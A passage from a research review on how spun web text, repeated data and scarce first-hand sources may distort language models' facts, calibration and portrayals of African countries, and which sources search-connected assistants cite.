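Spun text may still harm models' knowledge of obscure places. The questions in these tests are mainly about official statistics and famous facts, while content farms are more likely to write about travel or visas. A farm's invented description of a district's hotels or festivals could completely mislead a model without affecting its score on any of the tests.

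### Why a wrong answer does not reveal its cause

A test that only counts wrong answers cannot show whether an error came from missing information or from bad text. If a model gives the wrong founding date for a town in northern Ghana, it may have guessed because no page in its training data gives the date. It may also have learned a wrong date that twenty spun pages repeat, even though one page gives the right one.

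The model may also have learned something that its answer does not show. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained a simple statistical program to estimate figures such as county unemployment from a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The estimates were better than the model's written answers. But the program might have inferred unemployment from other things the model had learned about a county, so this does not prove that the model had stored the exact figure.

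Unfamiliar tasks also lower scores. In *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a test of fact-checking in ten African languages, one model's accuracy rose from 34%, about the same as guessing, to 77% when given three worked examples.

If eight models all give the same wrong date, they probably learned it from the same text, whereas eight different wrong dates probably mean they are guessing. Afolabi and colleagues have released every model's answer to every question, so anyone could check whether the models share wrong answers about Nigerian statistics. They would still need to trace the source of a shared mistake, because it might be an accurate report that has gone out of date.

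A training experiment could separate the two causes directly:

1. Researchers choose places with little coverage and collect facts about them from first-hand records, on subjects that content farms write about.
2. They find the pages about those places in an open corpus, and local readers mark which are spun.
3. They train four models from scratch on the versions of the corpus in the table below. Unrelated text fills any gap, so that every version is the same size.
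4. They ask all four models the same questions.

| Training text | Result if good text is missing | Result if spun text does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus as it is | Low score | Low score |
| Spun pages removed | Little change | Higher score |
| First-hand pages added | Higher score | Little change if spun pages still outnumber them |
| Both changes | Higher score | Higher score |

The two problems could also occur together. If only the fourth model improved, the places would need both more first-hand text and less spun text, since removing bad pages does not help a model learn a fact that no remaining page contains.

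Four small models are affordable by the standards of the *FineWeb2* experiments. Small models memorise few rare facts, however, so the differences might be slight. A common rule for the number of questions needed per model is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected score and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The rule gives them about a four-in-five chance of detecting it. For a score of 25% and a difference of five points, n is 1,200, twelve times as many questions as *NaijaFacts* has about Nigeria.

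## How copied text can distort a model's confidence

The tests of what models know about African countries count right answers but do not measure how confident a model was in its wrong ones, which matters to anyone deciding which answers to check. In theory, copied text could make a model more confident without making it right more often.

### Counting copies as sources

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a town in northern Ghana has a hospital, and begins by thinking yes and no equally likely, which is odds of 1 to 1. The reader then finds a page describing the hospital. If such a page is four times as likely to turn up when the hospital exists as when it doesn't, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. If two more people wrote similar pages independently, each page multiplies the odds by four again:

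1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Odds of 64 to 1 mean a probability of 64/65, or 98%.

If the second and third pages are rewordings of the first, they are no more likely to exist when the hospital is real than when it isn't, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. A reader who mistook the copies for independent sources would be 98% sure of claims that are true only 80% of the time. With five pages from one original, that reader would be 99.9% sure.

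A language model does not multiply odds like this, but copies can mislead it in a similar way. Suppose twenty spun pages give a town's founding date as 1905 and one first-hand page gives 1912. A base model, trained only to continue text, would answer 1905 about 95% of the time (20 in 21) if it matched its training text exactly. That probability matches how often the date appears in the text, but the twenty pages are only as reliable as the single source behind them. A model's probabilities can therefore be well calibrated as predictions of text but badly calibrated as estimates of what is true.

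### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a link between a base model's error rate and the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In their example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

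The argument goes in three steps:

1. The share of facts seen once, called the singleton rate, estimates how often the next question will concern a fact that the data does not contain. To see why, remove one mention from the data and ask whether the rest still contains that fact. It does not if the fact was a singleton. So if 20% of mentions are singletons, about 20% of new mentions should also be new facts.
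2. A model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, and a guess is right about once in 365 tries.
3. A calibrated base model gives dates about as often as its training text does. It therefore guesses on the missing birthdays instead of declining to answer.

The 2025 theorem puts this as a lower limit on the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

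Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model gives answers it rates as fairly likely with how often those answers occur in the training text. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the limit is 18% minus δ. With one million examples at the same rate, it is about 8% minus δ.

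A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because its answers would look nothing like the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which developers can later train to decline to answer.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements.
- The facts are arbitrary, so no rule predicts them. Birthdays fit, but sums do not.
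- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- There is only one way to write each fact.

Web text about under-documented places breaks all of these assumptions to some extent. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains falsehoods or states facts in several ways, so the lower limit should still hold in those two cases. Copying is a more serious problem because it breaks the assumption of independence.

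### What spinning does to the singleton rate

A hypothetical corpus has 1,000 mentions of towns' founding dates, and 200 of them are the only mention of their town, so the singleton rate is 20%. If a content farm then adds three rewordings of every page, the corpus has 4,000 mentions and no singletons, because every date appears at least four times. The estimated share of missing facts falls from 20% to zero, but the corpus has no new dates, so the next town someone asks about is as likely to be missing as before.

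The lower limit is then true but useless, since every error rate is at least zero. Kalai and colleagues also proved an upper limit, which shows that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate. For the spun corpus, that would imply almost no errors, which is wrong because a model would still have to guess the dates of the missing towns.

This is an inference from the theorem, and nobody appears to have tested it on spun text. It also depends on counting facts by meaning. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that paraphrases count as one statement in the theory. Software that compares exact wording would wrongly count every spun copy as a new text seen once.

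Removing copies first would correct the estimate, and Kalai and Vempala note that developers already put much effort into deduplication. But near-duplicate removal misses most thoroughly reworded pages.

### Experiments with repeated text

The nearest test of the spinning example is in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists of film facts such as actor, title and year. Counting about 6% of the training examples twice raised miscalibration and, in some cases, halved the share of false statements the model generated. Repeating every example equally returned both measures to their original values, because it left the proportions unchanged.

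Spinning every page equally would therefore make the estimate of such a model's errors unreliable without changing the model itself. But real farms favor topics that earn money, so their copies change the proportions.

Miao and Kearns also tested four small neural language models on invented biographies. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times at the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40% but increased miscalibration. Repetition made the model more likely to produce the facts it had seen most and less likely to produce facts it had barely learned. The effect was different in two GPT-2 models, which are built more like current chatbots. In those models, repetition at the end of training increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8% to 10%.

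The experiment counted all the repeated biographies as true. A model that favours repeated facts will make fewer errors if the copies are right, but it will just as readily repeat a content farm's mistakes. Miao and Kearns measured errors in freely generated text, where a model can lower its error rate by returning to the same few subjects. This would not help someone who asks about a town that rarely appears in the model's training data.

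Uzunoglu and colleagues found a clearer harm to calibration in a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They trained it to propose chemical formulas, using sets of 4,000 examples with different shares of singletons, meaning combinations of elements that appeared only once. After one pass through the data, calibration error was about the same for every share, but after three or five passes it was higher in sets with more singletons. If facts about places behave the same way, repetition would harm calibration most where first-hand text is scarcest. But the experiment repeated every example exactly, and chemical formulas follow rules that founding dates do not.

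Other studies of repetition measure effects other than confidence. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated documents do the most damage at an intermediate number of copies. When repeated documents took up 10% of the training computation, a 344-million-parameter model did only as well as one trained without repetition on 67% of the computation. *Merlin* (2026) cites an earlier finding that near-copies add to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies, so changing some of a text's words does not stop the copies from reinforcing it.

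Pythia, a family of open models, is an imperfect test of how repeated text affects a model. Its developers trained one set on an ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus without near-duplicates. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) explains that the smaller corpus had about 207 billion tokens, but both sets of models trained on about 300 billion. The "deduplicated" models therefore went through their corpus about 1.45 times, which brought repetition back.

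### Why accuracy scores do not measure calibration

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only help, so tuning a model to do well on such tests encourages it to guess confidently when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading.

Two models could each answer 28 of 100 questions correctly, about the share the strongest models got right on Nigeria in *NaijaFacts*. One makes up answers to the remaining 72, while the other declines to answer them. If refusals count as wrong, both score 28%, although only the second gives its users any warning.

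Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p exceeds t. With a threshold of 50%, each mistake loses one point, so the model that bluffs would score −44 and the one that declines would score 28.

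Measuring calibration requires the model's confidence in each answer, so a count of refusals is not enough. Models can also refuse too often. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe how training after the base stage can push models to hedge on obscure questions or decline to answer them, and can worsen their calibration on rare facts.

### Confidence in African languages

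Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, directly measured how confident models are when answering questions in English and 16 African languages. Seven open models took the main test, AfriMMLU, which has 500 four-option questions per language that professionals translated from an English test. Grimbly measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave its chosen option, and separately asked it to state its confidence as a percentage.

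The table's ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, probability of the chosen option | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Ranking score, confidence stated in words | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Share of questions a model can answer without exceeding its English error rate | 100% | 7.6% |

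In the last row, which uses the probabilities, a model would have to decline to answer about 462 of the 500 questions to be as reliable as it is in English. Low accuracy explains part of this, because even if confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the model could have answered only 50.8% of them at that reliability.

Calibration was also worse. Grimbly measured it by sorting answers into 15 groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The average gap was about 43 percentage points in African languages, 19 more than in English. Adjusting the probabilities for each language cut the gap to about 5 points. But the adjustment didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence, so the share of questions a model could safely answer did not improve.

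Some of the difference in ranking may arise because the questions are harder for the models in African languages. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the English ranking score was only 0.54. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method, but accuracy was still lower in African languages. Grimbly therefore does not claim that confidence itself is weaker in those languages.

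The questions cover general subjects such as elementary mathematics, so the result is an effect of language and doesn't measure knowledge of Africa. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models.

Overconfidence has causes other than copied text. Grimbly cites a 2026 study by Huang and others, which found that teaching models to follow instructions raised their confidence in many languages, including some absent from the teaching data, with little or no gain in accuracy. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. A chatbot's overconfidence about Chad may therefore come from this later training.

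### Invented figures and invented places

Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, tested whether four open models invent answers about particular countries. The questions covered 18 indicators, such as the number of AI publications or AI laws, in about 2,990 combinations of country, indicator and year. Hung asked each model every question in three wordings, which gave 35,880 responses. The basic wording asked for a number "if the information is available to you", which allowed the models to decline.

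Nearly all the responses gave a number, but 71.8% were more than 10% from the official value and only 27.4% were within that margin. Another 0.4% were vague descriptions without a number, and fewer than 0.1% were refusals.

Hung expected the models to do worst on poorer countries, but their accuracy was highest for Africa, at 35.1%, compared with 24.4% for Europe. One explanation Hung gives is that the 10% margin favours countries with small figures. That is doubtful for ordinary counts, since an answer of five publications is 25% off if the true number is four. It may hold for zeros, since a model can correctly answer "none" for countries that have passed no AI laws. Hung's other, more convincing explanation is that the hardest indicators, such as the computing power used to train AI models, have official values for only a few countries, most of them rich. Accuracy on those indicators was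 1.8%.

Hung labels the wrong figures "confident fabrication" but did not ask the models how confident they were. Hung also counts a figure that is 11% off the same as a wild guess. The study is good evidence that these models rarely decline to answer, but weak evidence about how sure they are or whether the problem is worse for Africa.

A test that uses invented places has a similar limit. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about cities, based on map data. Some asked which of several places exists in a city, and the options included a real place, a plausible name made up by a language model, and "None of the other options". Others were about roads, addresses and how places connect.

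Wang and colleagues conclude that models invent more about under-documented cities, but their results support this only in comparison with New York. The table averages the scores of the seven models they tested on all six cities.

| City | Which places exist | Guessing on those questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50.5% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| London | 41.6% | 43.2% | 39.6% |
| Beijing | 40.7% | 41.0% | 42.1% |
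| Cairo | 45.5% | 43.7% | 40.3% |
| Kabul | 47.1% | 41.7% | 40.5% |
| Sucre, Bolivia | 48.1% | 39.3% | 42.3% |

The models were better at judging which places exist in Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than in London or Beijing. The made-up names for the first three cities may have been easier to spot because the model that invented them probably knew less about those cities. Wang and colleagues analysed the types of error for Beijing and found that models rejected real places and connections more often than expected, relative to how often they accepted invented ones. They took this as a sign of missing knowledge.

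They also ran a version with a "Cannot Determine" option. Models that often chose it fell in the rankings, and some that rarely chose it rose sharply. Rankings used the share of correct answers, so caution lowered a model's score, as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

None of these studies links copied text to overconfidence about a region. Hung and Wang's team did not record confidence, Grimbly's questions were not about places, and the repetition experiments used films, invented people and chemical formulas. A direct test would need models whose training text is public, such as OLMo 2. For each fact about a place, researchers would count the pages that state it and the independent sources those pages draw on. If copying causes overconfidence, then among facts with a single source, the model's confidence should rise with the number of pages, while its accuracy should rise less or not at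 all.

Counting the pages would be the hard part. A public index can count exact copies of a sentence in OLMo 2's main training corpus in about thirty milliseconds, but *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) warns that changing a punctuation mark or line break is enough to hide a copy, so the index would miss nearly all spun text. Researchers would have to search for the names and dates instead, then have local readers identify which pages share an origin.

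## Stereotypes about African countries in model output

Questions about a birth rate or a founding date have right answers, so researchers can count a model's mistakes. People also ask what a country is like, or whether to visit it, and those answers are harder to mark. Critics often call a bad one a stereotype, a word that covers three separate faults:

- A false generalisation gives a whole group one trait, as in "Chadians are lazy".
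- One-sided framing selects mostly bad or exotic facts. An article on Chad that covers only war and drought may not contain a single false sentence.
- Generic text would fit almost any place, as in "Chad is a vibrant country with a rich culture".

A model can avoid one of these faults and still show the others. Africa No Filter asked four popular chatbots questions such as whether Africa is a slum. According to Makura, the chatbots rejected the most extreme stereotypes but kept describing the continent as "resilient", "diverse" and "vibrant". When asked which news about Africa they remembered, they mostly mentioned war, coups and famine. Makura gave no counts, so this is only an illustration.

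### Rating and ranking a country's people

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, tested five models for false generalisations by having them rate places around the world. Each prompt gave a place's coordinates, address and nearby landmarks, and asked for a score from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to all other inhabited places. The topics included how likeable, attractive, moral, intelligent and hard-working the residents were. No data could justify different scores, so the researchers counted a model as unbiased if it gave every place the same score, answered at random or refused.

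They used a rank correlation to compare the ratings with infant survival rates, a proxy for living conditions. This measure is 1 if two lists put places in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was positive for every model on each of these topics, and reached 0.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of intelligence. The lowest-rated places were mainly in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

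A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so Manvi and colleagues also calculated a bias score:

bias score = rank correlation × average distance of the ratings from their mean × (share of prompts answered)²

On morality, Gemini Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.63 and a bias score of 0.77, so they must have differed from their mean by at least 1.2 points on average. GPT-4 Turbo's bias score on intelligence was only 0.01, because it gave nearly every place the same rating. But ratings calculated from the probabilities behind its answers still differed slightly between places, and those differences had a correlation of 0.59 with infant survival.

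Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, found a similar ordering in GPT-4o-mini, which they queried 20.3 million times between March and May 2025. They asked it to choose between two places on 311 topics, such as which country has smarter people. For each topic they asked about every pair of 197 countries in both orders, a total of 38,612 queries. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model rejected it both times. On "smarter", most African countries were in the lowest group and Chad came last. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries to rank above the middle.

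The instructions required the model to pick one country, so a slight lean towards Finland over Chad would earn Finland the same point as a strong one. In the ordinary chat window, ChatGPT answered a question about the best country in the world with a list of criteria. The rankings therefore reveal associations in the model that most users would not see stated so directly.

### Stereotypes that Africans report

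People outside Africa wrote many of the older tests for stereotypes. StereoSet, a widely used one, covers seven African nationalities, but people in the United States supplied its stereotypes. Two newer sets come from people in African countries.

For the smaller set, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025), in *AfriStereo*, collected 1,163 stereotypes from 107 volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria. They paired each one with an opposite, such as "Igbo people are business-oriented" and "Igbo people are not business-oriented", and compared the probability that a model gave each sentence:

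bias score = log P(stereotype) − log P(opposite)

A score above zero means the model favoured the stereotype in that pair, which a model with no preference should do about half the time. Nine of the eleven open models favoured it in 63% to 78% of pairs, and Llama 3.2 3B had the highest share. The two exceptions specialise in biomedical and financial text.

Some of that preference may come from sentence length. Adding "not" makes a sentence longer, and longer sentences usually have lower probabilities, so a model might favour the shorter version whether it was about Igbo people or Norwegians. Repeating each pair with a different group would show how much of the preference depends on the group. The set also contains flattering claims such as "Old people are intelligent". Models favoured the stereotype most clearly for age and profession, and less consistently for ethnicity.

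*SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial models of late 2025. The team's local partners interviewed 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa by telephone, in each person's preferred language, and gathered 3,534 stereotypes. More than half concern ethnic groups, and 327 concern professions. Most of those about professions come from Ghana, where people described police as corrupt and nurses as unprofessional.

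The researchers gave each model two sentences, one containing the trait and the other the group, and checked whether it inferred one from the other. For example, "A corrupt person bought a coat" does not imply "A police officer bought a coat". The table shows how often three models endorsed the stereotype, first in English and then in the local language.

| Model | Kenya, Swahili | Ghana, Akan | Nigeria, Hausa | South Africa, Zulu |
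|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2% / 38.8% | 21.4% / 34.4% | 18.7% / 30.7% | 16.0% / 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.0% / 17.0% | 9.3% / 19.5% | 7.8% / 16.8% | 4.5% / 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5% / 26.9% | 14.1% / 29.5% | 15.8% / 30.2% | 12.1% / 17.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro endorsed more stereotypes than the older Gemini 2.5 in every country and language tested, and in several cases more than twice as many.

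Across all six models that Verma and colleagues tested, the stereotyping rate was higher in English than in the local language in only 7 of 24 comparisons, and in Akan and Hausa the local-language rate was always higher. Yet they write that models stereotype more in English in many cases, and suggest that models handle the regional languages too poorly to answer meaningfully. Poor command of a language could also explain the higher local-language rates, since a model that misinterprets a Hausa sentence may infer a link that isn't there. Results for harmless pairs of sentences in Hausa would show how often this happens, and results for European countries would show whether models stereotype African countries more.

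### Hardship, war and the economy

One-sided framing is harder to test than false generalisation, because each sentence may be true. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT Exhibits Bias Toward Developed Countries Over Developing Ones*, had ChatGPT write ten sentences about each of 20 countries. These were the ten highest and ten lowest scorers on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Nine of the bottom ten were African. Georgiou scored the words with a dictionary that rates them from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The average was positive for every country, but higher for the most developed group (0.13 to 0.20) than for the least developed (0.04 to 0.10).

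The dictionary counts "war" as negative whether or not there was a war. A fair account of South Sudan would probably mention its civil war and score lower than a fair account of Norway. The gap in scores therefore combines real differences between countries with any bias in what the model mentioned, and Georgiou's method cannot separate them.

In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) had five models write stories set in towns and villages in about 190 countries, using prompts such as a request for a story about a local family. About 47% of the stories set in Sub-Saharan Africa depicted hardship, compared with 20% of those set in North America. About 99% of all stories expressed joy. GPT-4 labelled the emotions, including those in its own stories. Many families in poorer countries do face hardship, and nobody can say what share of stories should mention it.

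In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers read 2,500 model-written descriptions of 50 cities and marked which themes each one covered. Economic themes appeared in 20% of descriptions of African cities, a higher share than for any other continent. Cultural themes appeared in 21%, a lower share than for Europe, North America or Latin America. The imbalance appears only in comparison with other continents, since descriptions of African cities mentioned culture about as often as the economy. One description of Mogadishu went straight from naming the city as Somalia's capital to the civil war.

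### Generic advice and missing cities

Bhagat and colleagues also asked the models for travel recommendations and measured how distinctive the answers were. A word raised the score if it was common in answers about one place and rare in answers about others, as "dosa" is for India. Answers about Sub-Saharan Africa scored 37% to 43% lower than answers about North America, depending on the model. The measure may overrate poor answers, because the researchers did not check whether the recommended places exist and an invented hotel name would count as distinctive.

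Models can also leave African places out of their answers. Qadri and colleagues collected 280 answers to questions such as which city an art lover should visit. None named a city in West, East or Central Africa. North African cities appeared in 2.9% of answers, and Cape Town, the only southern African city named, appeared in 4.3%. Questions that ask for a single city favor famous ones in every region, and London was the only northern European city the model recommended. But London appeared in 28% of answers and western European cities in 41%, while African cities came up mainly when the user wanted somewhere "authentic".

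Models can produce generic text even without training on bad pages. Badhe and colleagues explain that when a specific fact is rare, a model can often reduce its training error by predicting a common continuation. It may learn to call someone from eighteenth-century France a peasant because most people there were peasants.

The software that picks each word can make this worse by discarding unlikely words, as many systems do. Suppose a model completing a sentence about a town's usual dinner gives "rice" a probability of 50%, "stew" 30%, "fish" 15%, and the correct local dish 2%. A system that keeps only the most likely words, up to a total of 95%, will never name the dish, even though the model contains some information about it.

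### What happened when researchers added web search

These studies all measured finished models, whose answers reflect everything they learned in training. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, came closer to an experiment on web text by changing the text a model saw when it answered. They compared Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own with a version that could draw on Google search results and another that could draw on a collection of about 468,000 short texts, including Wikipedia summaries, names of dishes and landmarks, and descriptions of customs.

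The version with search did best on about 34,000 multiple-choice factual questions about daily life in ten countries. For Ethiopia, the only African country among the ten, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 74.2%. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club. Search also improved Gemini's judgments about whether a character's behaviour would be acceptable in a given country.

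The stereotype test contained about 4,600 questions such as "I know a person who is a fighter", with the options Albanian, Afghan, Filipino and Guyanese. The model could also write a question mark if it was unsure, and the researchers counted only that answer as correct. Gemini on its own did best of all the models and set-ups, but with search it chose the stereotyped nationality far more often.

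The researchers' test statistics show how different the two effects were in size. They used a paired t-test, which compares two set-ups on the same questions:

t = √n × m / s

The t-statistic is m√n/s, where n is the number of questions, m is the average change in score and s is the standard deviation of the changes. Because each answer is either right or wrong, s cannot exceed 1. On the 34,000 questions about daily life, t was 6.49, so the average gain was at most 6.49/√34,000, or 3.5 percentage points. Ethiopia's 14-point gain was therefore unusually large.

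On the stereotype questions, t was 63.19. The smallest drop consistent with that value is

t² / (t² + n) = 3,993 / (3,993 + 4,600) = 0.46

Search therefore cost at least about 46 points, assuming that the test counted each question once.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that web pages can encourage a model to treat stereotypes as facts. Their other set-up gives this some indirect support. Gemini did relatively well there, even though it could encounter 6,871 stereotypes in the text collection. One difference is that each of these entries began "One stereotype of", while a web page may state the same belief as fact.

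The search tool itself may also have changed how Gemini answered. Once a model receives search results, it may treat the question as answerable and stop using the question mark, whatever the pages contain. The researchers did not sort the retrieved pages by type, so they cannot say whether content farms, newspapers or forums supplied the stereotypes. They also did not report separate results for African nationalities.

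They also had Gemini write stories set in the ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. Neither search nor the text collection raised the ratings, though the study was large enough to detect a modest improvement. Search sometimes led Gemini to summarise a topic instead of telling a story, which lowered its scores.

### Rival explanations

Spun travel pages are only one possible source of these patterns. Each explanation predicts something different.

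| Possible source | What it would predict |
|---|---|
| Foreign news | War, coups and famine dominate, and the picture changes as the news does |
| Older books | Talk of tribes and primitive customs persists, whatever has happened recently |
| Post-training, when people rate a model's answers | The chat model stereotypes more than the base model it came from |
| SEO text | Descriptions are cheerful and interchangeable, especially on travel |
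| Real differences in living conditions | Hardship follows income, however much people write about a country |

Bhagat and colleagues provide the best evidence for separating the effect of a country's income from the effect of how often it is mentioned in training data. They compared models' travel advice and stories about each country with its income per person and with the number of times its name appears in the Pile, a large open training corpus. The distinctiveness of travel advice correlated more strongly with mentions (0.45 to 0.53) than with income (0.27 to 0.39). Hardship in stories correlated much more strongly with income (−0.38 to −0.54) than with mentions (−0.13 to −0.20).

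The generic text and the hardship in model output therefore probably have different causes. A shortage of text would explain the generic advice, while the hardship reflects either real poverty or the way people write about poor countries. Spun pages could also make the advice more generic, because they add mentions without adding information. The mention count can't show this effect because a spun page and a resident's account count the same. Rich countries also tend to get more mentions, so neither correlation is enough to identify a single cause.

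Post-training seems to hide stereotypes more than it creates them. Kerche and colleagues found that the model gave ties and refusals most often when asked which people were stupid, ugly or lazy, and least often when asked about safety, corruption and political stability. They suspect that human raters had trained it to avoid insults about individuals but not judgments about societies. When Le Beux and colleagues tried to generate more stereotypes for their dataset, safeguards in GPT-5, Claude and Gemini blocked negative content, but DeepSeek-V3 wrote 500 pairs, about 95% of which looked appropriate after a first review. DeepSeek-V3 had examples from the survey to imitate, so it may not have learned all of these stereotypes beforehand.

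Post-training may still cause some of the blandness. Badhe and colleagues describe how training on human ratings can push a model towards one generic style that drops rare details. Running the same prompts on a base model and its chat version would test this, and open model families such as OLMo 2 include both.

News and older books are harder to tell apart as sources of these stereotypes. Qadri and colleagues connect their results both to Western media coverage, which often ties Africa to instability, poverty and growth, and to colonial writing that portrayed Africans as primitive, and the themes they found fit either source. Comparing models trained on text up to different dates could help, because a portrayal drawn from news should change after a war ends, while one drawn from old books should not. African newspapers would be an imperfect control because some of their stories about other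 African countries come from foreign agencies.

Several people told Verma's team about a local stereotype that the Ewe in Ghana and the Kamba in Kenya practise witchcraft. Travel pages and foreign news rarely mention it, so a model that endorses it probably learned it from local websites or old ethnographies. The stereotype of corrupt police, by contrast, is found almost everywhere. Endorsement rates broken down by type of stereotype would show whether local or widespread stereotypes account for the high figures in Kenya.

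The most direct test of SEO text's effect would extend the search experiment. Researchers could keep the stereotype questions about African nationalities and supply the pages themselves, with a different type in each run: spun travel pages, foreign news, local journalism, and irrelevant pages of the same length. If the irrelevant pages produced as many stereotyped answers as the travel pages, the cause would be the addition of search results rather than their content.

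## Which sources search-connected assistants cite

As the search experiment with Gemini showed, the pages a model reads while answering can change its answers without any new training. ChatGPT, Copilot and other assistants can also search the web, so an answer about an African town may depend on a few pages that the software picks when someone asks. Such an assistant works in roughly four steps:

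1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages.
3. The software passes the text of some of those pages to the model.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with links to its sources.

Copies matter less in search than in training, because an assistant can rely on a single page near the top of the results. One good report about an under-documented place can therefore override a wrong date that the model learned from spun pages. One bad page can also be enough to produce a wrong answer, as when Google displayed the claim that no African country starts with K.

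### Citations about African crises

Hezron Ochiel examined 1,083 citations by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity for *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (African Arguments, August 2026). The citations came from answers to English-language questions about conflict, displacement, hunger and other humanitarian subjects in ten African countries. Organisations based in the country asked about received 60 of the citations, or 5.5%. United Nations agencies and other multilateral bodies received 68.8%. The five most-cited organisations, led by the children's agency UNICEF and the refugee agency UNHCR, received 40.3%.

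Ochiel could not capture every source for some of the assistants, so the article also gives separate results for ChatGPT, whose sources were available for all 90 questions. ChatGPT's results were similar, with 7.2% of citations going to local sources and 70.9% to multilateral ones.

More than half of the local citations (31 of 60) came from Kenyan organisations. If the citations were spread evenly over the ten countries, about 29% of those on Kenya were local, compared with 3% for the other nine countries together. None of the 100 citations on the Democratic Republic of the Congo was local, nor were any of those recovered for Sudan, and Somalia had only one local citation. Ochiel suggests several possible reasons, including language and the many humanitarian organisations with regional offices in Nairobi. Kenya and Nigeria, which did best, both have a large English-language press, while people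 in Congo publish mostly in French. Asking the same questions in French would show how much of the gap comes from language.

The count classifies pages by who published them, not who gathered the information, so a citation to a foreign institution can still lead to first-hand evidence. A UN report on displacement, for example, may rest on interviews by Sudanese staff. In a follow-up on the same index, *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* (Whitehead, 2026), 28 of the 33 answers that cited a local organisation also cited a UN one.

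### Domestic news in Latin America

Ochiel's figures include no ordinary search engine for comparison, so they cannot show whether assistants cite fewer local sources than Google would have listed. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, made that comparison for news about nine countries.

The researchers took events from GDELT, a database that groups the world's news coverage by event. All the events dated from late April and May 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models would have to search. For each country they collected the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned events, then removed those that were not really about the country. That left 1,901 events. A language model wrote a question about each one and translated it into Spanish, Portuguese or French.

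The researchers sent the questions to three search engines and four language models, in English and in the local language, with the user's location set either to the country or to the United States. They made 49,207 requests in total. They kept the first ten results from each search engine and analysed only the news outlets.

Search engines gave local users, who asked from inside the country in its own language, 41.3% domestic news on average. The table shows how many percentage points each model was above or below that average.

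| User | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local (in the country, local language) | −3.6 | −9.2 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Diaspora (in the US, local language) | +1.5* | −4.1 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist (in the country, English) | +5.9 | +1.0* | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner (in the US, English) | +3.4 | −0.4* | −2.3 | +1.8 |

*Too small to distinguish from zero.

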